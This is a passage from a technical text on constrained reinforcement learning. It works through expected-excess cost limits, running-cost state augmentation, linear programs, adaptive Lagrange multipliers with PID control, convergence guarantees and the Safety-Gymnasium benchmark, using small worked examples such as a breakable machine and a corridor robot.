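Now suppose the two-round problem allows an expected excess of up to 0.25. The return enters the combined utility linearly, so the reward earned so far doesn't affect which action is best, and the agent needs to track only its cost so far.

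The calculation works backwards from the second round. If the first round incurred a cost, the risky action adds 2 to the discounted return, but with probability 1/2 it also causes an excess of 2. This adds 1 to the expected excess, so the action's value is 2 − λ. The safe action is worth 0.5, so the two are equal at λ = 1.5. If the first round incurred no cost, the risky action is worth 2 because it cannot cause an excess, so it is better for every λ.

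In the first round, the risky action is best for every λ. If λ is below 1.5, the agent then takes the second risk every time, for a return of 6 and an expected excess of 0.5. If λ is above 1.5, it takes the second risk only after a free first round, for a return of 5.25 and no excess. The dual value is the minimum over λ of

max(6 − 0.5λ, 5.25) + 0.25λ,

which is 5.625, at λ = 1.5. As with the machine that can break, the right multiplier leaves a tie, and the limit settles how often to take each action. The optimal policy takes the second risk half of the time after a first cost and always after a free first round. Its expected excess is exactly 0.25 and its return is 5.625.

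| Permitted expected excess | Best return, ignoring the first cost | Best return, reacting to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| 0.25 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

Reacting to the first cost helps most when the limit is tight. It also halves the value of an extra unit of permitted excess, from 3 for an agent that ignores the first cost to 1.5 for one that reacts to it.

### A running total in current units

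A policy that depends on the state, the running total and the time is cumbersome, and for some utilities a change of units makes the time unnecessary. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, replace the discounted total with a quantity that they call *stock*. After each reward or cost R, the stock changes from Z to

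Z′ = (Z + R)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the total in the units of the next step. If G is the return from the start and G′ the return from step t, the stock Z at step t satisfies

Z + G′ = (Z₀ + G)/γᵗ,

where Z₀ is the initial stock. Controlling Z + G′ therefore controls Z₀ + G, up to a known factor. Bäuerle and Ott used this quantity in 2011 to optimise conditional value-at-risk.

For a cost limit b, the stock Z starts at −b, so −Z is the remaining budget. In the two-round problem, the stock starts at −4. A cost of 4 in the first round raises it to (−4 + 4)/0.5 = 0, which leaves no budget for the second round. A first round with no cost changes it to −4/0.5 = −8, which leaves enough budget for a cost of 4 in the second.

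In the original corridor with γ = 0.9 and b = 5, one simple rule is to drive fast whenever the remaining budget is at least 1. The budget starts at 5 and falls to 0.59 after six fast steps. It then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with each slow step and passes 1 just before the twelfth step overall. This rule produces the earlier policy that brings the total cost to exactly 5, but the robot no longer has to store its history or track the time.

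Moghimi and Ávila Pires use the same quantity to restate the 2006 problem, replacing G with the total Z₀ + G. The limit is then part of the starting state, so one policy can serve a range of limits.

### Which utilities dynamic programming can optimise

Ávila Pires and colleagues use distributional dynamic programming. For each state and stock, the algorithm stores the whole distribution of the remaining return instead of only its mean. It compares actions by adding the stock to each action's return distribution and computing the expected utility.

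For an infinite discounted run, their guarantee places two conditions on u. The first concerns scaling. For some constant α, every x must satisfy

u(γx) − u(0) = α [u(x) − u(0)].

Multiplying all outcomes by γ then leaves their ranking unchanged, which is necessary because the stock expresses them in different units at each step. The excess max(x, 0) satisfies this condition with α = γ, but only because the initial stock already includes the limit. The function max(x − 4, 0) would fail because scaling x moves it relative to the fixed threshold. The exponential function also fails, which is consistent with the 1995 finding that the optimal policy for exponential utility depends on time.

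The utility must also be *Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in x changes u(x) by at most L times as much, for some fixed number L. Under both conditions, the expected utility of the nth policy in policy iteration is below the best possible by at most a constant times Lγⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this bound falls below 1% of its initial value after 44 iterations.

| Utility | What the policy needs besides the state | Guarantee with the stock alone |
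|---|---|---|
| Linear | nothing | infinite discounted runs |
| Excess over the limit | stock | infinite discounted runs |
| Squared excess | stock | finite runs only |
| Indicator of passing the limit | stock | finite runs only |
| Exponential | time | only without discounting, in finite runs |

Chance constraints use the indicator function. It satisfies the scaling requirement in the sense that multiplying by γ does not change which totals are above zero, but it jumps at zero and so is not Lipschitz. Ávila Pires and colleagues show the consequences with an agent that is indifferent between waiting and collecting a reward, like the postponing agent in the discussion of λ-optimal actions. Value iteration can start from the optimal distribution and still, at every iteration, produce a policy that waits forever. Policy iteration can alternate between an optimal policy and a worthless one.

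In a finite run, the last step breaks the tie. The direction of the jump also matters, as it did for the existence of a best policy. If the aim is to keep the total cost at or below b, an agent that takes only exactly optimal actions achieves the best probability of doing so. But the error bound still does not apply, so an algorithm's approximate solutions have no general guarantee. Ávila Pires and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary or a weaker one would suffice.

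With constraints, the combined utility f − λg must satisfy the scaling condition, which limits the choice of f and g. A linear return and an expected excess both scale with γ, so their combination satisfies it. A squared excess scales with γ², and a threshold indicator does not scale. Combining either with a linear return breaks the condition, because the return and the constraint then behave as if they had different discount factors.

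The remedy is to keep the time in the state as well. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) tracks both the accumulated cost and the current discount factor, and allows a different discount factor for each cost. *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) tracks the elapsed time along with the accumulated cost because the time between decisions is random.

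### Truncating the run and rounding the total

With the time and the total in the state, a general utility leads to an infinite problem. Two approximations make it finite.

Discounting allows the run to be cut off. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the earlier bound shows that all steps from T onwards contribute at most γᵀ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, this is 0.108 for T = 43 and 0.097 for T = 44, so 44 steps are needed to keep the tail error to at most 0.1. The same bound applies to costs. For a limit on the expected excess, lowering b by 0.1 in the shortened problem ensures that the policy meets the original limit, whatever it does after the first 44 steps.

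The number of possible totals also has to stay manageable. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that this number generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even a cost that is always 0 or 1 can produce 2⁴⁴ discounted totals over 44 steps, about 18 trillion. The paper therefore restricts the totals to a grid. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rounds every reward up to a multiple of a fixed step, so that undiscounted totals stay on the grid. With discounting, one has to round the total itself after each step.

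Rounding costs up, rather than down, is safe because the recorded total is then at least the true total in every run, so a policy that meets the limit on the grid also meets it with the true costs. This holds for any constraint function that increases with cost, including a threshold.

### A linear program over the enlarged states

Let xₜ(s,y,a) be the probability that, at step t, the process is in state s with a total cost of y so far and the policy takes action a. For an ordinary expected return and one utility constraint on the total cost, the program is to

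maximise Σ γᵗ r(s,a) xₜ(s,y,a)

subject to Σₐ xₜ₊₁(s′,y′,a) = Σ p(s′ | s,a) xₜ(s,y,a) for every t, s′ and y′,

Σ g(y) q(y) ≤ 0, and xₜ(s,y,a) ≥ 0.

In the equation for s′ and y′, the sum on the right runs over all s, y and a for which y + γᵗ c(s,a) rounds up to y′. The probabilities at step 0 must match the starting distribution. The probability q(y) that the run ends with a total cost of y is a linear function of the variables for the last step.

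The function g of the total cost can have any shape, including jumps, because the program uses only its values on the grid. These values are fixed numbers, so the constraint is linear in the probabilities even when g is nonlinear. This is the main advantage of enlarging the state. The policy follows from the solution as in the basic linear program.

In the two-round problem, the agent has probability 1/2 of starting the second round with a total cost of 4. Each unit of probability assigned to the risky action there adds 1 to the expected excess, so a tolerance of 0.25 allows a probability of 0.25. The agent therefore takes the risky action half the time it reaches this state, which matches the result of the multiplier method. The policy randomises only in this enlarged state. In general, one constraint requires at most one extra action across all steps, states and totals, for the same reason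 as in the basic linear program.

With 100 states, 200 levels of the total, 44 steps and 4 actions, the program has

100 × 200 × 44 × 4 = 3.52 million

variables and 880,000 balance equations. If the objective is also a curved function of the return, the program has to track a second total. With another 200 levels, the number of variables rises to 704 million. By contrast, a constraint on single-step rewards, like the one that Haskell and Jain studied, leaves the state unchanged and needs only 400 variables.

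Two hundred levels may also be too few. They give a total between 0 and 10 a grid step of 0.05, so 44 roundings could produce an error of up to 2.2. Limiting the accumulated error to 0.1 would take 4,400 levels and about 77 million variables. *Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (2015) bounds the loss from using a grid for unconstrained problems whose costs and transition probabilities vary smoothly. In its numerical example, the values converged as the grid grew from 10 to 250 points.

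### A smaller program for the expected excess

For a limit on the expected excess, the rescaled total makes the program much smaller. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a utility satisfying their two conditions is equivalent to an ordinary discounted reward on the enlarged state. For the excess, the construction is easy to follow. Let w = −Z be the remaining budget in current units. When a cost c arrives, charge the agent only for the part that the budget does not cover:

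max(c − max(w, 0), 0).

The discounted sum of these charges equals max(C − b, 0). In the two-round problem, two costs in a row lead to a charge of 0 and then a charge of 4, which discounting reduces to 2.

The limit on the expected excess is now an ordinary expected-cost constraint, so the infinite-horizon linear program from the section on expected costs applies, with no cut-off or time index. If costs are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the exact budget matters only between 0 and 10. An agent with a budget of 10 or more can never overspend, because even the maximum cost leaves it at least (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10 for the next step. Once the budget is negative, every further cost adds in full to the excess, so one level is enough for all negative budgets.

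With 200 levels, this program is more accurate and has about 80,000 variables instead of 3.52 million. Each step rounds the budget down by up to 0.05, but these roundings are discounted, so together they remove at most 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.45 from the budget. The program's optimal return therefore lies between the best returns for limits of b − 0.45 and b, and its policy meets the original limit.

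A limit on conditional value-at-risk requires an additional search over the threshold t in its formula. For each fixed t, the constraint is a limit on the expected excess over t, so one can solve the program for a grid of thresholds and keep the best policy. Raising t increases the formula's value by at most the same amount, so a search with thresholds 0.1 apart does at least as well as an exact search with the limit lowered by 0.1.

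### Guarantees for exponential constraints

Exponential constraints do not satisfy the scaling condition, so they require including the time in the state and using a cut-off. Kumar M, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, studied them for finite models with an exponential objective and any number of limits on expected and exponential costs. They considered only policies that use the current state and the time, and proved that an optimal policy exists among these whenever some policy meets the limits.

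They also give two approximations, both of which shorten the run to T steps and use an arbitrary stationary rule afterwards. One tightens the limits to make up for the missing tail. If costs are at most 1 in absolute value, a limit on an expected cost falls by γᵀ/(1−γ), while a limit on E[exp(θC)] is divided by

exp(θγᵀ/(1−γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and T = 44, this lowers the exponential limit by about 9% for θ = 1 but by 38% for θ = 5. Strong risk aversion therefore requires a longer run. For θ = 5, getting the reduction below 10% takes 59 steps.

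For a large enough T, the tightened problem gives a policy that meets all the original limits and is as close to optimal as desired. This requires a condition similar to Slater's: arbitrarily close to every policy that only just meets the limits, there must be one that meets them with some slack. Kumar M and colleagues admit that this condition can be hard to check, and give an example in which the result fails without it.

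The other approximation loosens the limits by the same amounts and does not need the condition. Its policy may violate the original limits, but a large enough T makes both the violation and the error in the objective as small as desired. The theorems guarantee that a suitable T exists but do not give a formula for it.

Kumar M and colleagues also solve the shortened problems with a linear program over enlarged states, but they keep every possible total instead of rounding. With 100 states and 4 actions, a single exponential cost can then produce 16 million enlarged states after two steps and 6.4 billion after three, so larger problems need a grid.

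Their last step is a problem even in small models. They average the program's solution over the running totals to get a policy that uses only the state and the time, which discards information the solution may depend on. In the two-round problem, E[exp(C)] is 29.4 for the policy that takes the second risk only after a free first round. Averaging turns it into a policy that takes the second risk half of the time regardless of the first round, and E[exp(C)] rises to 72.2. A policy that keeps the running totals avoids this error and can also earn more reward than any policy that ignores them.

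## Training an agent with an adaptive multiplier

Linear programming and dynamic programming need the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, an agent can use *reinforcement learning* to learn a policy by acting and observing what happens. With an expected-cost constraint, most reinforcement learning methods alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier.

### One cycle of training

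Suppose an agent controls the machine that can break, but does not know how often running it fast breaks it. The expected discounted number of repairs must again be at most b = 1.5. The agent starts with some policy and some multiplier, say λ = 2, and runs the machine many times. From these runs it estimates the policy's expected return and expected cost. It also forms a *critic*, a set of estimates of how much reward and cost tend to follow each action in each state.

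The agent then makes the policy slightly more likely to choose actions for which the reward minus λ times the cost is above average. Finally, it sets the multiplier to

max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − b)),

where Ĉ is the estimated cost and η is a step size. With Ĉ = 2.4 and η = 0.1, λ rises from 2 to 2.09, so repairs count for slightly more in the next cycle. If the cost were below the limit, λ would fall. The maximum with 0 rules out a negative multiplier, which would reward breakdowns. Methods like this are called *primal-dual*, because they adjust the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together.

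Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use separate critics for reward and cost because a single critic for r − λc becomes outdated whenever λ changes. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, because otherwise a large multiplier can change the policy so much in one step that learning becomes unstable.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

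An engineer can also skip the last step, keep λ fixed for a whole training run, and try another value if the final cost is wrong. This is often good enough if there is only one limit, training takes little compute, and small deviations from the limit are acceptable. If the harm has a known price, such as the bill for a repair, the engineer can subtract it from the reward and may not need a limit.

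A multiplier that works well for one task may be useless for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 in five environments. The largest value that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. The optimal λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies it by 10. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's effect on the policy so that reward and cost have equally strong effects at λ = 1. In their tests, learning then proceeded almost identically when they varied the reward scale by a factor of 100.

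An adaptive multiplier does not always give better results than a fixed one. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three methods on eight simulated robot tasks, testing each task at two cost limits. Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, the update rule above had the highest return in 7 of the 16 cases, a variant with proportional control (explained below) in 6, and a fixed multiplier in 2. In the remaining case, all three exceeded the limit.

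The fixed multipliers came from a sweep over 25 values, which took 2,000 of the study's 2,480 training runs. Even so, their average cost was over the limit in 7 cases, compared with 4 for the simple update rule. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, so a value that works on average can still fail in a particular run. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), a learned multiplier led to fewer and smaller violations than any fixed value tested.

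### Specifying behaviour by how often it occurs

Fixed penalties become much harder to tune when there are several requirements. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a video game character that had to navigate to a goal. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement, they tried seven penalties between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward.

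With only the marker requirement, all seven penalties produced a character that met it, and many of these characters also navigated well. When the character also had to avoid lava, only 2 of the 49 combinations of penalties produced a character that navigated well and met both requirements. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

Roy and colleagues then replaced the penalties with limits, each with its own adaptive multiplier. Every cost was an *indicator*, equal to 1 in each step where the character showed a certain behaviour and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time the character spends on that behaviour. A designer can therefore set a limit such as "at most 1% of the time in lava" without first finding out what range of costs is realistic.

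These experiments set limits on up to five behaviours. With any one limit, the character learned to reach the goal while meeting the limit in 3 million steps. With all five, it met the limits but did not learn to reach the goal, because it settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a limit. Roy and colleagues therefore added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The multiplier for this requirement also served as the main reward's weight whenever it was larger than the reward's own weight. After 10 million steps, the character met all the limits and reached the goal. The method also worked on a larger, more realistic map with four limits, where training took up to 50 million steps.

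They also found that a multiplier can grow out of control if the agent takes a long time to find a policy that meets the limit. In one test, they required the character never to touch the ground, which is impossible, then switched to an achievable limit after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had become so large that performance collapsed. When they normalised the weights on the reward and the limits so that they added up to 1, learning remained stable.

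Some fixed penalties might still work for three requirements, since a grid search with seven values per penalty can miss a narrow range. The 1% limit applies to an average, so it allows a character to spend one run in a hundred entirely in lava. The study later became a chapter of Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which concludes that no method of specifying rewards suits every application.

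### Why the policy and the multiplier oscillate

For the machine, the best policy switches from always fast to always slow as λ passes 2.89. An agent that changes its policy gradually does not jump between these extremes, but it can still swing back and forth. Let x be the discounted number of fast steps, so that the expected cost is 0.45x, and suppose that each cycle makes the updates

x ← x + α(1.3 − 0.45λ) and λ ← λ + η(0.45x − 1.5).

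x and λ both stay constant only at the saddle point, where x = 3.33 and λ = 2.89. Suppose training starts with x = 3.33 but λ = 0. Repairs carry no penalty yet, so the agent runs the machine fast more often and the cost rises above the limit. This raises λ, but x keeps rising until λ reaches 2.89. The cost then falls, but λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. By then λ is far above 2.89, so the cost drops well below the limit. With α = η = 0.01, the expected cost swings between about 0.2 and 2.8, and a full swing takes about 1,400 cycles.

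Stooke and colleagues compare the multiplier update to *integral control*, in which a controller responds to the sum of all past errors. Such a controller reacts late, and in their experiments the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

Larger multiplier steps reduce the oscillation. With η = 0.04, the machine's cost swings only between 0.85 and 2.15, and each swing takes half as long. Stooke and colleagues observed the same effect with a simulated four-legged robot, but very large steps also lowered its return. The multiplier then jumped between extremes in response to noise, leaving the agent little chance to learn to earn reward.

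### Ways to reduce the oscillation

*Averaging* does not stop the oscillation, but it uses all the policies instead of only the last. The machine's average cost over a full oscillation is 1.5, so choosing one of the stored policies at random before each run meets the limit on average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every policy and that the chosen policy may violate the limit badly. Other policies that randomise only once share the second drawback.

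Slower multiplier steps give the policy time to adapt before λ changes again. In 2005, Borkar proved that a method of this kind eventually converges. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2018 and called it *reward constrained policy optimisation*. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the critic should learn fastest and the multiplier slowest. The step sizes for each should have an infinite sum, so that learning never stalls, but their squares should have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. Steps of 1/k in cycle k have both properties.

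*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) also recommends a much lower learning rate for the multiplier than for the policy, because higher rates sharply reduced performance in its tests. However, Stooke and colleagues point out that if the multiplier changes slowly, the policy may violate the limit for many cycles before the penalty is large enough. The policy may also fail to settle, because a policy that adapts fully to each λ still jumps between the machine's two extremes.

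*Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control* is the remedy that Stooke and colleagues propose. It sets the multiplier to

max(0, K_P(Ĉ − b) + K_I I + K_D max(0, Ĉ − Ĉ_prev)),

where I is the running sum of past values of Ĉ − b, reset to zero whenever it would become negative, and Ĉ_prev is the previous cost estimate. The proportional term reacts to the current violation immediately. For the machine it acts like friction, so x and λ spiral in towards the saddle point. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. The integral term is still necessary, because the other two vanish once the cost stays at the limit, while λ has to remain at 2.89.

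With the four-legged robot, adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of K_I. But the gains K_P, K_I and K_D also need tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that setting the proportional gain too high makes the multiplier oscillate, and that setting the derivative gain too high makes it overreact to noise. Spoor and colleagues tested a single setting without the derivative term, and its average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of their 16 cases. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries to avoid such tuning by continuously estimating disturbances to the learning process and compensating for them.

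*Regularisation* changes the problem slightly so that the final policy itself converges. One method gives the agent a small bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. In the original corridor, where a fast step earns 3 and a slow step earns 1, the two are equally good at λ = 2. With a weight of 0.1 on entropy, the best probability of driving fast is 0.73 at λ = 1.9, 0.5 at λ = 2 and 0.27 at λ = 2.1. The policy now changes smoothly with λ, and at λ = 2 its expected cost is exactly 5, the limit.

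One can also regularise the multiplier by adding (τ/2)λ² to the function that it minimises, which changes the update to

max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − b − τλ)).

For the machine with α = η = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, each swing is about half as large as the one before, but the policy settles at a cost of 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.89 = 1.79, above the limit of 1.5. With τ = 0.01, the final excess is only 0.03, but each swing is less than a tenth smaller than the one before. Ding and colleagues prove that tightening the limit by a suitable amount can remove the final violation.

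*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the entropy bonus alone may not be enough. The bonus smooths the problem only if the agent finds the best policy for each λ. For a fixed policy, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian is still 0 if the cost is below the limit and as large as possible if the cost is above it. The quadratic term removes this jump.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

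Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021), in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, prove a theorem for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities and learns from a single unbroken run. The model has finitely many states and actions and N constraints, and every reward and cost lies between 0 and 1. (The paper uses lower limits on utilities, which are equivalent.) The theorem has two assumptions:

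- Slater's condition holds with a margin of at least ξ > 0 for every limit. The paper's formula leaves out the limits, but its bound on the multipliers requires a margin relative to them.
- Under every policy, the state's distribution approaches a unique long-run distribution. After k steps, the distance between the two is at most C₀ℓᵏ, where C₀ and ℓ < 1 are the same for all policies and starting states.

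At each of K steps, the agent takes one action and updates the critic, the policy and the multipliers. It keeps the multipliers between 0 and 2/(ξ(1−γ)). It picks its action uniformly at random with probability ε so that it keeps exploring. The critic's step size is proportional to K^(−1/2), the policy and multiplier step sizes to K^(−5/6), and ε to K^(−1/6), with suitable constants.

Let Gₖ be the expected return of the agent's policy at step k, Cᵢₖ its expected cost under constraint i, and V the best return within the limits. Then, in expectation over the data,

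(1/K) Σₖ (V − Gₖ) ≤ A N² log K / K^(1/6) and

(1/K) Σₖ Σᵢ max(Cᵢₖ − bᵢ, 0) ≤ A N² log K / K^(1/6),

where A does not depend on K or N.

The second bound counts only violations, so policies that satisfy the constraint cannot offset those that violate it. But both bounds apply to averages over all the policies during training, and the last policy may be much worse. Convergence is also slow. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps. The paper also assumes that the long-run probability of every state has a positive lower bound that holds for all policies. The machine does not satisfy this assumption, because it never breaks if it always runs slowly.

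Newer theorems cover the final policy. The table leaves out logarithmic factors except where they are the main term, and all the results assume Slater's condition.

| Method | Guarantee applies to | Work needed for an error of ε | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | average over training | 1/ε⁶ samples | fast mixing under every policy |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | final policy | 1/ε⁶ updates | exact evaluation of each policy |
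| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | final policy | log²(1/ε) updates | exact evaluation, every state a possible start, unique optimal state frequencies |
| Lu and colleagues, many policy steps per multiplier step | final policy | 1/ε² updates | exact evaluation |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per multiplier step | final policy | 1/ε^3.5 updates | exact evaluation, good initial policy |

The optimistic method of Ding and colleagues takes a trial step, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using the gradients from the trial point. If the policy and multiplier are circling the saddle point, these gradients point further inwards than those at the starting point. The number of updates grows very slowly as ε shrinks, but it also depends on a constant that differs between problems and can be large.

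Many earlier results on the final policy allowed only one constraint or required every state to be a possible starting state. Lu and colleagues remove several such restrictions. Their method regularises both the policy and the multiplier λ. It changes λ slowly, so the policy for one value is nearly right for the next, and a single policy step is enough to update it. With K policy steps per multiplier step, the exponent in the table is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which is 3.5 for one step, 2.75 for two and about 2.4 for three. At the end, the method solves the regularised problem once more with the final multiplier to obtain the policy.

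With one policy step, halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates, compared with 64 times for the regularised method of Ding and colleagues. However, each update uses the exact return and costs of the current policy. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate these, so the number of updates cannot be compared with the number of samples in the theorem of Zeng and colleagues.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses limits that apply separately in each state. It trains a neural network to output a multiplier for every state, uses a quadratic penalty to stabilise training, and proves that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions.

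### Violations during training

Training may produce thousands of policies that violate the limit before it produces one that meets it. This does not matter for a simulated game character, but a real machine needs a repair after every breakdown during training. Stooke and colleagues therefore also measure the sum of all violations during training. Proportional control reduced this sum in all four robot tasks for which they report it.

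*Constrained policy optimisation*, introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. It chooses policy changes that should not increase the cost too much, using a bound on how much the expected totals of two similar policies can differ. Each update requires a time-consuming search for a suitable step. Stooke and colleagues report that simpler multiplier methods did as well or better in a 2019 comparison. *GUARD* (2023) also found multiplier methods generally safer. Constrained policy optimisation and its variants earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained methods, but had trouble keeping complex robots safe.

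Theoretical work often adds up the violations over T training episodes. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, prove that, for their algorithm, both the total violation and the total loss of reward grow roughly in proportion to √T, so with 100 times as many episodes, the average violation per episode is about a tenth as large. Their result covers finite models with episodes of fixed length, and holds even if the agent must estimate the limits from noisy observations, as a self-driving car might on unfamiliar roads. Assuming limits stricter than the estimates reduces violations but also lowers reward.

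Their total violation lets episodes below the limit cancel out those above it. If the machine's agent always ran fast in 48.3% of episodes and always ran slowly in the rest, the total would stay near zero, even though nearly half of the episodes would have an expected cost of 3.10. If only excesses counted, the average violation would be 0.77 per episode and would not shrink with more episodes. Zuo and He mention other work that also achieves slower-than-linear growth under a stricter measure, but only for known limits.

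### Learning from stored data

In *offline* learning, an agent learns from existing records, so it can avoid any violations during training. The multiplier update requires the expected cost of the current policy, but the records may contain little information about that policy. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, measure coverage by dividing how often a policy takes each action in each state by how often that state and action occur in the data. The higher the largest ratio, the worse the data cover the policy.

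Suppose fast running makes up only 1% of the machine's records. Under the optimal policy, it accounts for a third of the discounted steps, so the ratio for fast running is 33. For a policy that always goes fast, the ratio is 69. A primal-dual method that tries this policy before reaching the optimum must estimate its cost from records that cover it even less well, and an error in that estimate moves λ in the wrong direction.

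Ko and colleagues return to the linear program, which lets them avoid evaluating intermediate policies. Their algorithm weights each record so that the weighted data resemble what a good policy would produce, and it optimises the weights, the policy and the multipliers together. The number of records it needs to get within ε of the best return and of the limits grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε². The data need to cover only an optimal policy, but the engineer has to know a bound on that policy's highest ratio. Earlier methods with guarantees needed data that cover all policies, needed to know how the data arose, or had to solve optimisation problems that are intractable in general.

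If the machine's records contain no fast running at all, the ratio for the optimal policy is infinite and the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also requires a model that can represent the optimal policy's weights and the expected totals of every policy. Ko and colleagues show that if the model can represent only the optimal solution and certain related value functions, the algorithm may find a false saddle point, where neither side can improve within the model but the policy is not optimal. In tests on simulated robots, their algorithm was competitive with strong existing methods.

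## Training an agent under a utility constraint

An adaptive multiplier also works for a utility constraint, but the agent needs more information than it does under a limit on mean cost. It has to track how much of its budget it has used and predict how total cost varies between runs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires meet both needs with a method they call *utility-constrained policies*. In their experiments, the agent maximises its expected return while keeping the expected amount by which its total cost exceeds a budget b close to zero.

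### How the method works

The method modifies soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. It trains one neural network as the critic and another, the *actor*, to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A small entropy bonus keeps the actor exploring.

The agent observes its running cost along with the ordinary state. Like stock, the running cost starts at −b, and it increases by each cost c the agent incurs.

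Each training episode starts with a random integer budget from 0 to 30, so a single network learns to act under all 31 budgets. After training, the user can pick a budget by setting the starting value of the running cost.

The critic predicts 100 quantiles of the future cost rather than its mean, at the levels 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%. To learn a 90% quantile, for example, training penalises underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, so the prediction settles at a value that a tenth of outcomes exceed. Separate critics predict the reward.

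To estimate the expected excess of an action, the actor adds the running cost to each predicted quantile, replaces negative results with zero and takes the average. Suppose 5 units of budget remain. One action adds a cost of exactly 4, and another adds either 0 or 8 with equal probability. Both have a mean cost of 4, but the expected excess is 0 for the first action and 1.5 for the second. With 20 units left, neither action can exceed the budget, so the agent can take whichever earns more.

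Finally, each of the 31 budgets has its own multiplier λ, which weights the penalty for excess cost in episodes that start with that budget. The usual update raises λ if the average excess in those episodes is above a small tolerance ε and lowers it otherwise. The number of budgets used in training also affects the return. In one driving task, the return at a budget of 5 was 0.1 after training with 4 budgets, 25.4 with 13, and 30.1 with 31.

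The critic can miss very rare disasters. If one run in a thousand costs 10,000, the expected excess over a budget of 25 is about 10. At the start of a run, even a perfectly trained critic would miss this excess, because its highest quantile is at 99.5%. The multiplier update uses the costs of real episodes, so it would raise λ after such a run, but a higher λ has no effect on the actor while the critic predicts no excess.

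### Why the method needs a tolerance

An excess is never negative, so with ε = 0 the multiplier could rise but never fall. An untrained agent often exceeds its budget, and the high λ from that early period would make it too cautious for the rest of training. A limit of zero also rules out Slater's condition. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore use ε = 10⁻⁶, and they tested two other values on the same driving task:

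| Tolerance | Return at budget 0 | Cost at budget 0 | Return at budget 25 | Cost at budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 0.8 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 26.2 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 28.4 | 1.8 | 33.9 | 11.5 |

A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ has a surprisingly large effect at budget 0. Under the update rule as written, undoing a single update with an average excess of 0.1 would take about 100,000 updates without any excess. One possible explanation is that common optimisers enlarge very small steps.

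The trained agents far exceed the tolerance. At budget 0, all cost is excess, so an average cost of 1.5 is 1.5 million times the tolerance. In practice, the constraint strongly discourages agents from exceeding the budget but does not guarantee that their cost stays within any particular limit.

### The Safety-Gymnasium benchmark

*Safety-Gymnasium* extends OpenAI's Safety Gym, providing a set of simulated tasks for comparing constrained learning methods. In its navigation tasks, a robot drives to a series of goals, pushes a box to them, presses buttons or moves around a circle. It incurs costs for entering hazardous areas, touching fragile vases or pillars, colliding with moving objects called gremlins, or leaving the permitted area. In the velocity tasks, a simulated body such as a four-legged "ant" earns reward for moving forward and incurs costs for moving too fast. The usual limit is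 an average undiscounted total cost of 25 per episode.

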